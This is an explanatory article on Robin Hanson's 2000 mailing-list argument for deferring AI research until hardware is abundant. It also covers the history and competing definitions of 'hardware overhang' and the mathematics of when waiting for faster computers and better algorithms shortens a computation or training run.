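# Hardware overhang and the argument for postponing AI research until computing power is abundant

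## The proposal to postpone AI research until computers are fast enough

Computer hardware has become cheaper and faster for decades on a fairly regular schedule, but progress in artificial intelligence (AI) software has been much harder to predict. In October 2000 the economist Robin Hanson concluded from this that if slow computers are the main thing holding AI back, funders should mostly stop paying for AI research, invest the money, and pay for far more research once computers are fast enough. This is the waiting argument, the claim that resources spent on AI research before hardware is adequate would achieve more if saved and spent later.

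### The exchange of October 2000

Hanson made the suggestion on the Extropians mailing list, an e-mail forum that the Extropy Institute ran for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. It was an odd place to advise putting off AI research. Max More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997) dates the list to 1991 and names the development of AI among the institute's aims, alongside life extension and moving off the planet. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a critical portrait from the month before the exchange, describes a group that combined libertarian politics with a wish to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible.

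The thread began on 6 October, when the subscriber J. R. Molloy (2000) posted *AI: Rodney A. Brooks online papers*, a list of papers by Rodney Brooks, the director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brooks's team had moved on from small robots to a humanoid called Cog. A photograph that MIT published with an article by Brooks (2000) shows Cog playing with a Slinky next to the bank of computers used for its vision.

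Hal Finney objected within the hour. Finney was a programmer and an early developer of PGP, the e-mail encryption program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hal Finney dies at 58; software developer and privacy activist* (2014). According to Nathaniel Popper's *Hal Finney, Cryptographer and Bitcoin Pioneer, Dies at 58* (2014), he was also a regular on several futurist mailing lists and later became one of the first users of Bitcoin. In his message (2000), Finney granted that robots that walk and carry things have practical value, but he suspected that laboratories gave their robots faces partly because faces attract funding. He saw the goal of AI as a mental architecture of roughly human ability, and he did not think that building a head that nods brought anyone closer to it. Some researchers defended the robots by arguing that intelligence only develops through contact with the real world.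 Finney disagreed, writing that AI programs were still so primitive that simulated environments offered them plenty of challenge. Meanwhile, the people building robots were spending time on layout, lubrication and repair that they could have spent trying out new cognitive structures.

Molloy disagreed the same afternoon. He answered that a human infant without a face and hands might also end up with a lower IQ, and he called robotics the most promising development since people first considered AI feasible.

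Hanson joined the discussion on 10 October. He was then an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University, but he had previously worked in AI research. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, a staff biography, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and BenBella Books' *Robin Hanson* includes AI among his subjects in those years. Hanson's message (2000) quotes Finney's complaint about wasted effort but does not discuss robots. "I think there is a real possibility that AI research is mostly hardware limited," he wrote. If so, the best strategy would be to skip most of the research for now, invest the money, and spend much more on research when the hardware was good enough. Any immediate spending on long-term AI research would then be wasteful, with or without robot bodies.

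Molloy replied that hardware was already ahead of software and that the gap would widen as quantum or molecular computers arrived, at least for software that people write by hand. He put his hope in genetic programming, a technique in which a computer generates many programs, tests them, and breeds new ones from the best. He said that "in the long run" he completely agreed with Hanson's conclusion.

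Molloy's agreement with Hanson is strange, because if software is the bottleneck, faster machines do not relieve it, and a funder who waits for them gains little. Molloy did not explain how he got from one view to the other, but genetic programming could connect them. It replaces programmers' thought with a very large number of trial runs, which require computing power. Someone who expects such a search to work can treat a shortage of software as a shortage of hardware, so waiting makes sense again. Otherwise, Molloy's premise is an objection to Hanson. Most later discussion of the waiting argument involves the same disagreement about whether computing power can substitute for human insight.

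Other subscribers had been arguing about the bottleneck that week in a thread called *Let's hear Eugene's ideas*. The writer Damien Broderick had suggested that AI might depend on brute improvement of the hardware after all. Molloy replied that more than half of all people have an IQ of around 100 or above, yet very few can do calculus, so most people lack the right programming rather than the right brain. This analogy is weaker than it looks, because it shows that hardware of a certain quality is not sufficient for calculus but leaves open whether the computers of 2000 had reached that quality.

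Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, thought that both limits applied. He argued that below some threshold of memory and speed, even provably optimal software would not get past human level. In a second message, written on 6 October, four days before Hanson's and not in reply to him, Leitl reached a different practical conclusion from Hanson's. He argued that researchers should first use the machines they had to search for a general method of making computers act intelligently, with hints from neuroscience and simulated evolution, and only then look for the best match between method and machine. On this plan, early research is useful even when the hardware is far too weak for the final system.

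The thread also covered the dangers of AI and whether governments would one day restrict the research. Hanson wanted to wait in order to save resources, and his message does not mention danger.

### Moore's law, training and running

Hanson could speak of "waiting for the hardware to get good enough" because everybody on the list expected hardware to improve without any help from AI researchers. They based this on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on the most economical chips was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to about two years, which means 32-fold growth in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty.

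Moore's law describes an industry trend in the number of transistors on a chip, not in the speed of programs. People often use the name more loosely for growth in price-performance, the amount of computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. On the list, Leitl pointed out that denser chips do not automatically make faster computers, and he estimated that continuing the trend after about 2014 would require circuits made of molecules. A funder who waits is counting on computers to keep getting faster, but Finney, in a passage that Leitl quotes, warned of a "Moore's Wall", at which computer speeds would level off as those of earlier technologies had.

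AI systems need computing power, or compute, for both training and running. Training produces the system. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers step by step until the program performs well on a large set of examples. Running means using the finished system, for instance to answer a question or steer a robot. Developers pay for a training run once and for running every time someone uses the system. For large modern systems, training takes vastly more compute than any single use.

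Hanson's message does not separate these stages, so "good enough" could refer to either. Hardware might be too slow to run any program of human ability. It might be fast enough to run such a program but too slow to train it. Or it might be adequate for one training run but too expensive for the hundreds of failed attempts from which researchers would learn how to do it. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whom Molloy named in support of the claim that software lags behind hardware, had addressed running in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which estimates the processing power and memory a machine would need to match a human brain. A date for brain-sized hardware does not settle when training becomes affordable, so a patient funder could not use it to decide when to start spending.

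### The argument in three premises

Hanson gave the argument in three sentences and added a fourth to play it down. In full it needs three premises:

1. Hardware is the main limit on progress in AI. More compute would speed progress up greatly, while more researchers or ideas would do little.
2. Later research needs little of what early research yields, or later researchers can redo it cheaply.
3. The money keeps its value in the meantime, and its owners do in fact spend it on AI research later.

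The conclusion is that funders should defer most long-term AI research.

The message states only the first premise. The other two are assumptions behind its advice to skip the research and "invest the money somewhere."

A small calculation shows how much the proposal depends on its first premise. Suppose a funder invests $1 million intended for AI research and waits twenty years, while the price of compute halves every two years. Even if the investment only keeps up with inflation, the money will then buy about a thousand times as much compute. It will buy no more hours of a programmer's time, and probably fewer, because wages tend to rise faster than prices. Waiting therefore helps the funder enormously if the research lacks compute, but if it lacks people who understand the problem, the funder has lost twenty years and gained only the return on the investment.

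The second premise matters because research results also contribute to later research. A method developed on slow machines may be the starting point for the next method, which may in turn lead to another. Cheap compute later on can replace this chain of work only if fast machines let researchers go through the same steps quickly or skip them. If each step takes years of human thought, postponing the first step also delays the last, even though it may still save money.

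The third premise can fail because the investment does badly, which is an ordinary financial risk, or because it does well and the money is then spent on something else. Hanson wrote of an "optimal strategy" without saying whose it was, and no single body has ever controlled all the funding for AI research. A government agency that turns down a grant application in 2000 does not normally set the money aside for AI research in 2020. The plan is at least possible for a private foundation with its own endowment.

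All three premises and the conclusion are matters of degree. Hanson said "mostly" twice, once about the hardware limit and once about how much research to skip. A funder who accepted everything he wrote could still pay a few people to keep the field going, or to test occasionally whether the hardware had become good enough.

### What Hanson claimed and what he meant by waste

He called the premise about hardware "a real possibility" and made the rest of his argument conditional on it. He also conceded that this waste might be "small potatoes" compared with the other big wastes in the world. He gave no probability or date in the message.

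The advice covered only what he called "long-term-goal-directed" research, meaning work intended to bring human-level AI nearer. A program that sorts mail or plays chess repays its cost when people use it, so its owner has no reason to wait. Hanson had drawn a similar distinction three years earlier on the same list. Days after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Hanson (1997), in *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, remarked that a narrow system built by ordinary software engineering had reached yet another milestone. He wondered how long the drawbacks of generality would hold back programs with human breadth. One drawback was slow execution, which faster computers fix. Others were the labour of writing and testing the code and of encoding human common sense. Faster computers don't directly reduce that labour, so Hanson had already given a reason in 1997 to doubt the first premise.

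Two decades later, Hanson still did not treat hardware as sufficient. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a group that studies the future of AI, he argued that people could not yet reproduce all the small, messy things that insects do, although computers had reached the capacity of an insect's brain. This is compatible with the message of 2000, since hardware can be the main obstacle at one time and not at another, but it suggests that he had proposed the hardware premise as a hypothesis without being committed to it.

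In this argument, research is a "waste" if the same money could have achieved more in another use, even if the results are sound and interesting. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost. Suppose $1 million of AI research in 2000 advances the field by one unit of progress, while the same million, invested until 2020 and then spent on AI research, would advance it by ten. Spending the money in 2000 therefore yields nine fewer units than waiting. Finney had used the word in much the same way about robots, but his better alternative was different AI research in the same year, while Hanson's was AI research in a later year.

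In the 2019 interview, Hanson applied this reasoning to research on the risks of advanced AI. He argued for holding back because people will know more later and the resources they save will have grown by then. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war. He weighed these reasons against the chance of "an especially early leverage", a point at which a small effort now can achieve what a large one later cannot. The message of 2000 includes no such exception but would need one, because a discovery that opens up a whole line of research is this kind of early leverage.

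In 2000 people could do little more than judge whether the argument sounded plausible. Since then compute has become far more plentiful. Doubling every two years for twenty-five years would multiply it by nearly 6,000, and AI developers now also buy far more machines than any laboratory had then. We can therefore weigh each premise against what has happened since, by looking at whether AI improved when the hardware did, whether the successful systems rest on methods that people worked out on slow machines, and how an investment made in 2000 would have fared against the falling price of compute.

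The test is hard to apply because researchers did not follow Hanson's advice and kept working while hardware was inadequate. There are results from early research, but no example of a field that waited to compare them with. Although old ideas are easy to find in modern systems, it is much harder to say how long people with modern computers would have needed to find them for themselves.

Hanson's message also leaves out a side effect of waiting. Computers keep improving while the research is paused, so when someone finally writes the software, there may already be enough machines to run many copies of it. Writers on AI call this a hardware overhang.

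## What a hardware overhang is

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time someone develops the software to run them. If the owners of that hardware use it to run AI, the world probably goes from having no powerful AI systems to having many almost at once. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which developers finish the software before the hardware to run it becomes cheap. The first powerful AI is then very expensive, and such systems remain rare.

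Suppose a program can do the work of a good engineer. If each copy needs a billion-dollar supercomputer, a few governments and companies will each gain the equivalent of one engineer, and hiring a person will be far cheaper. If the same program runs on an ordinary office computer, it could add the equivalent of millions of engineers within weeks.

### How to measure it

The size of an overhang is a ratio:

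size of overhang = available compute ÷ compute that one copy needs

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Suppose that the world's computers can together perform 10^21 operations per second when someone finishes the AI software, and that one copy needs 10^15 operations per second. The ratio is 10^6, so a million copies can run at the same time.

Suppose the same program had been ready twenty years earlier. With hardware doubling every two years, the world would have had about a thousandth as much compute, or 10^18 operations per second, enough for about a thousand copies. Twenty years before that, a single copy would have needed roughly all the world's computers, and any earlier, nobody could have run the program at full speed.

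These figures are invented, but the effect of the delay does not depend on them. If available computing power doubles every two years, a program that arrives ten years later will have 32 times as much to run on, whether one copy needs a laptop or a warehouse full of machines.

The ratio is expressed in copies because copies are easy to count. An owner with a million times the necessary compute could also run fewer copies faster, or build a larger version of the system. But a million machines that can run a million copies can't necessarily make one copy run a million times faster, because some calculations need the result of one step before the next can begin.

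Nobody can calculate the ratio in advance, because nobody knows how much compute a program needs until somebody has written it. People usually use estimates of the brain's processing power, such as Moravec's, instead. According to an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, the brain's methods are very unlikely to be the most efficient ones for a computer, because natural selection did not shape the brain to be a model for AI. If a better method needs a thousandth of the compute, the overhang is a thousand times larger than the brain-based estimate. The overhang could also be smaller than the estimate, since a first working program may be much less efficient than a brain.

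### The idea and the name

The idea is older than the name and came up on the same mailing list as the waiting argument. In spring 2001, less than seven months after Hanson's message, Leitl argued there that hardware was improving much faster than people's ability to write software for it, so more and more of its capacity went unused. He expected trouble once somebody found an evolutionary method that used the machines far better and bred an AI with it. Anders Sandberg (2001) replied in *Keeping AI at bay* that Leitl was assuming a sudden jump in software quality. At the time, buying more hardware was cheaper than speeding up slow programs. If Moore's law slowed for a while, companies would have a strong reason to get more out of the machines they already had, and the gap could narrow gradually.

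Sandberg's objection also applies to the later concept. If software lags behind hardware but catches up in small steps, each improvement uses some of the spare computing capacity, and no overhang results. Many powerful systems can appear at once only if software lags behind hardware and then improves from inadequate to powerful fairly quickly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a case for such a jump in *Hard takeoff* (2008), which he wrote during a long debate with Hanson about how fast AI would develop. He thought hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that people owned extremely fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking. Getting the theory right could therefore bring an abrupt change.

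The phrase "hardware overhang" appears, in quotation marks, in Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk that he and Carl Shulman had given the day before. The published version of the talk, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), discusses an argument from Moravec and others that cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, that the software will probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

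In his post, Sandberg asked how much spare hardware there would be when the first human-level AI ran. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers would build the system as soon as they could afford a big enough machine, so it would fill the largest computers of its day and leave little room for further copies. If software is the bottleneck, hardware would pass the necessary level and keep improving while researchers were still working on the software. When they finally succeeded, they would have a hardware overhang and could immediately run many copies, or fast or big versions.

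In a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the term "computing overhang" for much the same idea as Sandberg's. LessWrong contributors worked on an entry titled *Computing Overhang* in October 2012. Its revision history includes a citation of the chapter, although the entry defines the term differently.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he discussed how quickly AI might move from human level to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, he thought that hardware might be little obstacle at that stage, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. This idea is slightly broader than Sandberg's overhang, which consists of computers that exist when the software arrives, because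 a project that buys more machines may also use computers that manufacturers have yet to build.

### Four meanings

Sandberg and AI Impacts use the term for hardware that can run many copies of a finished system. The term also has three other meanings.

The LessWrong entry applies "computing overhang" to any situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power "far more efficiently than before." Here the denominator of the ratio falls, because each copy suddenly needs less computing power. The entry's example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, according to a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. The example shows how much algorithms can improve, but the gain took fifteen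 years, so a company that adopted each new method as it came out would not have noticed an abrupt change.

A third meaning concerns compute that developers could buy but haven't. Andy Jones's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (July 2020), written shortly after OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, describes an overhang as a period in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't because nobody has realised that it is possible. Jones thought that the world might be in such a period then, and suggested that GPT-3 could prompt Google, Facebook and others to start projects a hundred times larger within months. His post begins with another user's remark about the chance of a "hardware overhang," but the term he defines is just "overhang." In his version, the algorithm may already be known, but no developer believes that a much larger system would be worth the money.

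The fourth meaning comes from the debate about pausing AI. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) notes that the word has many meanings and uses it for the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable, mainly by scaling up training, if they wanted to and were allowed to. This is naturally measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a rule has capped training runs at 10^26 total operations while laboratories have become able to afford 10^28, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. Five years earlier, AI Impacts had published a definition about running finished systems rather than training new ones.

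Jones's gap and the gap after a pause are the same quantity with different causes. In both cases, developers could carry out a much larger training run than anyone has yet. Jones thought they had not recognized the value of doing so, while a pause forbids it. "Training-compute overhang" is a clearer name for both gaps, and leaves "hardware overhang" for the number of copies of a model that existing machines can run. The two overhangs can differ enormously. A laboratory that has just finished the largest training run anyone can afford has no training-compute overhang, but it may have enough hardware to run many copies of the resulting model.

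The confusion led to a proposal to drop the term. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short LessWrong post, reports that researchers were using several definitions and that the author's friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common answer was that there is already enough hardware for human-level AI. The post calls this concept useless. A reply in the comments explains that people with arbitrarily good methods could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so a claim that the hardware is sufficient means nothing unless it specifies which methods people have. The post recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time. If the community does want one official definition, it suggests the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

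One commenter defended the concept, which the post had dismissed. The commenter argued that even if nobody can list all possible methods, it makes sense to ask how likely it is that researchers are one or two findable insights away from building human-level AI with much less compute than the largest training runs already use. This seems right, and it improves on the popular answer by asking about the probability of discoveries instead of making a claim about hardware. The same commenter proposed distinguishing overhangs that exist before the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, from those that exist after it. An overhang after AGI would be the additional intelligence that AI-assisted research could soon get out of the compute used to build the first AGI.

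The proposal did not settle what the term means. A commenter at AI Impacts thought that people had recently become less likely to use "overhang" to mean that finished systems need little computing power to run. But devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, returned to the 2018 AI Impacts definition, saying that it matched the original use. Sandberg's 2010 post supports that claim.

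### Which hardware counts

The definition leaves open what "available" means. Nearly all the world's computers are already in use, for example to handle bank payments, stream films or run older AI programs. AI Impacts sensibly counts hardware that owners can divert to AI, but owners will want payment and take time to agree. The discussion under *Taboo “compute overhang”* includes the suggestion that forecasters should consider how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could choose to use, rather than the global supply.

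Suppose the developer in the invented example owns 1% of the world's 10^21 operations per second and can rent another 9% within a year. It can run 10,000 copies on the first day and 100,000 after a year, but it may never reach the million that the global ratio allows. An estimate of an overhang should therefore include a date and a price. The price may rise as the developer rents more, because other customers want the same machines. Higher prices would encourage manufacturers to build more, although this takes longer than renting.

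It is harder to decide whether machines already running weaker AI count as part of the overhang. In a discussion for the *Superintelligence 6* reading group, one participant asked why there would be any spare resources when AI reaches human level, since developers would already have put them to use with weaker AI. Another replied that the ability to use resources might itself jump, for instance if the weaker systems could not read at all. Both can be right, because a data centre full of mediocre AI has no idle processors, but its hardware still counts as part of the overhang if the owner can replace the old program with a much better one overnight. The upgrade would turn many weak systems into many strong ones, and it would matter less if the weak ones were already doing much of the same work.

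Hardware may also be unsuited to the software. A count of operations per second leaves out memory and the speed at which machines exchange data. If the 10^21 operations per second were spread over ten billion phones, each capable of 10^11, the ratio would still come to a million copies, but each copy would need 10,000 phones working together over a mobile network. If the program had to move large amounts of data between processors at every step, the phones could not run even one copy at a useful speed. Leitl's 2001 scenario avoided this problem by assuming very fast optical networks between the machines. The number of copies an actual system can run is the number of separate clusters of machines that can each hold and run one, which is never more than the simple ratio.

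The definition is harder to apply to a system that takes vast amounts of compute to train but little to run. In a comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a reader guessed that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs, the processors developers usually use to train neural networks, and that the finished model could run on about eight. On these figures, the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies of the model as soon as training ended.

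The same reader expected the mismatch to grow. A model three times as large takes about three times as much computation to run but about nine times as much to train, because developers usually also train a larger model on more data. To train it in the same time, the developer needs nine times the hardware, which can then run three times as many copies. devrandom expected that the hardware used to train an AGI-level language model could run millions of instances at once. This is much higher than 1,250, partly because it concerns a future system and partly because one set of processors can run many instances at once, each serving a different conversation.

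Suppose that training a model takes 10^27 operations and lasts 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. The developer must then have hardware that performs 10^20 operations per second. If running one copy of the model takes 10^15 operations per second, the same hardware can run 100,000 copies once training is over.

This fits the AI Impacts definition, since the hardware for many copies exists when the software is ready, but it does not fit Sandberg's 2010 account. He expected a project at the limit of what researchers could afford to have little computing power left for further copies. That holds if running the system takes most of the computing power. If training takes most of it, a project can spend its whole budget and still end up with a large overhang, because the machines used for training are then free to run large numbers of AIs. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware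 overhang"?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI, makes this point against people who hoped that fast AI development would prevent an overhang by using up the spare hardware.

### Overhang and the waiting argument

The argument for waiting assumes that hardware is the scarce input. In Sandberg's account, a large overhang arises because software is scarce. The machines have been good enough for years, but nobody knows what to run on them. Hardware and software cannot both be the scarce input at the same time for a system that is no harder to train than to run. If hardware holds AI back until the day the software works, the ratio of available to required computing power on that day is close to one.

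Both claims can be true at different dates. In the invented example, the hardware for one copy exists forty years before the ratio reaches a million. Ten years before that hardware exists, the world has only a thirty-second of the compute that one copy needs, and a funder who says that hardware is the obstacle is correct. Once the hardware for one copy exists, better machines only increase the number of copies that could run, and they don't bring the program any nearer if researchers still lack the method. Someone could therefore have accepted Hanson's premise in 2000 and still expected a large overhang several decades later.

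Molloy replied to Hanson that hardware was already ahead of software, which amounts to saying that the threshold had been crossed by 2000. Neither man could have shown that he was right, because the threshold depends on how much compute the AI program would need, and nobody had written that program yet.

The compute needed for training complicates this division by date. Researchers may lack the compute to train a system until the day they succeed, and the next day have enough to run 100,000 copies of it. In that case, hardware was the scarce input throughout the research, as Hanson supposed, and there was still an overhang, so a large overhang does not prove that a lack of ideas delayed AI.

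## When it pays to wait for a faster computer

Hanson does not say in his message how long a funder should wait. Ten months earlier, a group at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory had answered that question for a simpler case, a single long calculation. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) showed that a scientist with a fixed budget can sometimes finish sooner by taking time off first and buying the computer later. The paper is half a joke, and the group says in a footnote to the title that they wrote it in two days, but the mathematics is correct.

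### One long calculation

Suppose a calculation takes N months on the best machine the scientist can afford today, and the speed she can buy for the same money doubles every 18 months. If she waits s months before buying, her machine will be 2^(s/18) times as fast. Counting from today, she finishes after this many months:

finish time = s + N·2^(−s/18)

The first term is the time she spends waiting, and the second is the time the computation takes. A longer wait shortens the computation, so she needs to know whether waiting longer saves more time than it adds.

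The first month of waiting delays the start by one month and shortens the computation by about N × (ln 2)/18 months, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Waiting therefore saves time overall only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. This threshold is called the critical run time. Each further month of waiting saves less than the one before, so if the first month doesn't reduce the total time, no later month will either.

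For a longer job, she should wait until one more month would save exactly one month of computing. Setting the two equal gives

best wait = 26 × ln(N/26)

At that point the job takes 26 months on the machine she buys, however large N was to begin with.

Gottbrath and colleagues consider a job that would take 41.2 months on current machines. The best wait is 12 months, after which machines are 1.59 times as fast and the computing takes 26 months. The scientist finishes after 38 months, 3.25 months sooner than if she had started at once. But if she waits 25 months to start a job of about 40 months, she finishes no earlier than she would have without waiting.

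Waiting saves little time on jobs just above the threshold but an enormous amount on much longer ones. A job that would take ten years on today's machine is best started after 40 months, and it then finishes five and a half years from now. Twenty years is the best wait only for a job that would take about 22,000 years on today's machine. This is the kind of gap Hanson had in mind if the computers of 2000 were thousands of times too slow for AI.

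The formula minimises the time until the scientist has her answer, while Hanson wanted to save money. If she cared only about the cost of the computing, she would never start, because next month's machine could always do the work for less. She needs some reason not to delay, and the formula assumes that she wants the answer as early as possible.

### How fast computers and algorithms improve now

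The same reasoning works for any steady rate of improvement. If a fixed budget buys g times as much speed each year, then

critical run time = 12/ln g months

and the best wait is the critical run time multiplied by ln(N/critical run time). Doubling every 18 months means a g of 1.59, which gives the original 26 months. Faster improvement shortens the critical run time, so waiting pays for smaller jobs.

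The rate of hardware improvement has changed little since 1999. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year since 2023. At that rate, the critical run time is 30 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives almost the same rate, about 1.5 times a year, for the past six decades.

Growth has been less steady than the average suggests. Epoch AI calculated the rate from quarterly sales of 24 kinds of chip and found growth of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then a rough doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The critical run time is 17 years at 6% growth and 17 months at an annual doubling. A buyer in early 2023 could not have known which rate to use in the formula.

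A developer who waits gains from better algorithms as well as faster hardware. Algorithmic progress means improved methods that achieve the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. A new training method that needs a third of the operations helps a developer as much as machines that run three times as fast. Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the two gains multiply. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date.

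A common estimate of algorithmic progress is a factor of about 3 a year, which on its own gives a critical run time of 11 months. Multiplying it by hardware progress of 1.49 a year gives a factor of 4.5 and a critical run time of 8 months. In early 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed three sources in which the compute requirement for language models halves every six to eight months, a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because one source is about the cost of running finished models and another is about the compute needed to train them.

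*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the cost of running models falls. The researchers calculated the cost of putting models through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, at the cheapest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone may download and run, where competition leaves sellers little profit to cut, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. Epoch AI gives a much wider range for the yearly fall in running costs at fixed performance, a factor of 9 to 900. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to newer models writing far more text before they answer, which a price per word does not capture.

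They also found that running the best model of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models grew larger and reasoned for longer. So customers who wait can pay less for an existing level of ability, but those who always want the best model pay more.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability increases with compute, since the training recipe stays the same within each family while the amount of compute varies. It attributes the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year, but the range runs from 1, which would mean there is no algorithmic progress to wait for, to 50. Most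 of the spread comes from the choice of family, with Llama 2 implying a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20.

The highest of these estimates comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several levels of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the models that each reached it with less training compute than any before, and draws a line through them. Averaging the lines with one weighting shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 60 a year, while the median line gives 16. The paper's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

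Each line is based on few models, and the individual results range from 2 to about 30,000 a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong, a critic argued that the result depended on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the result fell from 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that 3 was too low.

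They were discussing how fast others catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and knows from the start that the goal is attainable. The rate of catching up is the right one to use for someone who plans to wait and then build what already exists. Hanson's funder wants human-level AI, which nobody had built in 2000, so the funder cannot count on that rate.

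Anson Ho, who led the *Rosetta Stone* paper, later reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He found estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.1× to 300× a year for the main stage of training. His best guess for training as a whole was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The estimates differ partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually infer it as the improvement that growth in training compute does not account for, so any error in the compute data carries over into the estimate.

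The table converts the estimates into critical run times, first for algorithmic progress alone and then with chips improving by a factor of 1.49 a year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Factor a year | Critical run time, algorithms alone | Critical run time, with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 1 | none | 30 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues (running) | 3 | 10.9 months | 8.0 months |
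| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 | 6.7 months | 5.5 months |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | 10 | 5.2 months | 4.4 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 4.3 months | 3.8 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | 2.9 months | 2.7 months |

The factors from 3 to 60 differ twentyfold, but the critical run times with hardware included differ only threefold, because the formula takes a logarithm. The choice of factor matters more for a developer deciding when to begin a particular training run than for a funder planning over decades. The funder would wait whichever factor was right, if the job were large enough and the rates held.

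*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but this includes growth in company spending. A funder with a fixed sum should leave out the spending growth.

### The longest useful training run

Epoch AI has applied the same reasoning to the training of large models. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagined a developer who has a fixed budget and a deadline T and must choose a starting date S. Starting early leaves more time for training, while starting late means better hardware. If the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate r, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor g, the total compute by the deadline is proportional to

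e^(rS) × (T − S)

This is largest when T − S, the length of the run, equals 1/r years, which is the critical run time again. Gottbrath and colleagues looked for the earliest finish for a fixed amount of work, and Sevilla and colleagues looked for the most work that could be done by a fixed finish date, but both arrived at the same length of run. A developer who trains for longer than that loses to a competitor who started later with better hardware.

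With hardware progress alone, the limit came to 3.6 years. Adding algorithmic progress, based on Hernandez and Brown's finding of a 44-fold gain over seven years, reduced it to 1.2 years. This is the source of the report's headline figure of 14 to 15 months. If budgets also grow while the developer waits, the limit falls to 6.5 months.

Epoch AI corrected errors in those numbers in 2022 and 2023, and in May 2026 it added a limit of 10.2 months for a developer who buys new chips during the run but cannot change the training method. The report's introduction still gives less than three months for a developer who cannot upgrade the hardware, although the corrected table lists 6.5.

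The change in the rates matters more. In a 2025 update, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by 1.35, and got a limit on training time of 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. It also found that the training time of the largest language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and expected it to reach the limit around 2027. With the newer hardware figure of 1.49, the limit would be 8 months, and with Anson Ho's best guess for algorithms, it would be less than five.

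The model leaves out some options that real developers have. Those who rent machines have a reason to wait even longer and then train briefly on many processors at once. Those who own their machines can save a half-trained model and continue on better hardware, sometimes with a better method too, as commenters on *The longest training run* pointed out. Developers who can switch like this lose less by starting early. One commenter recalled that the Human Genome Project changed its sequencing method partway through, under pressure from a faster rival, and that the two finished their first drafts at about the same time.

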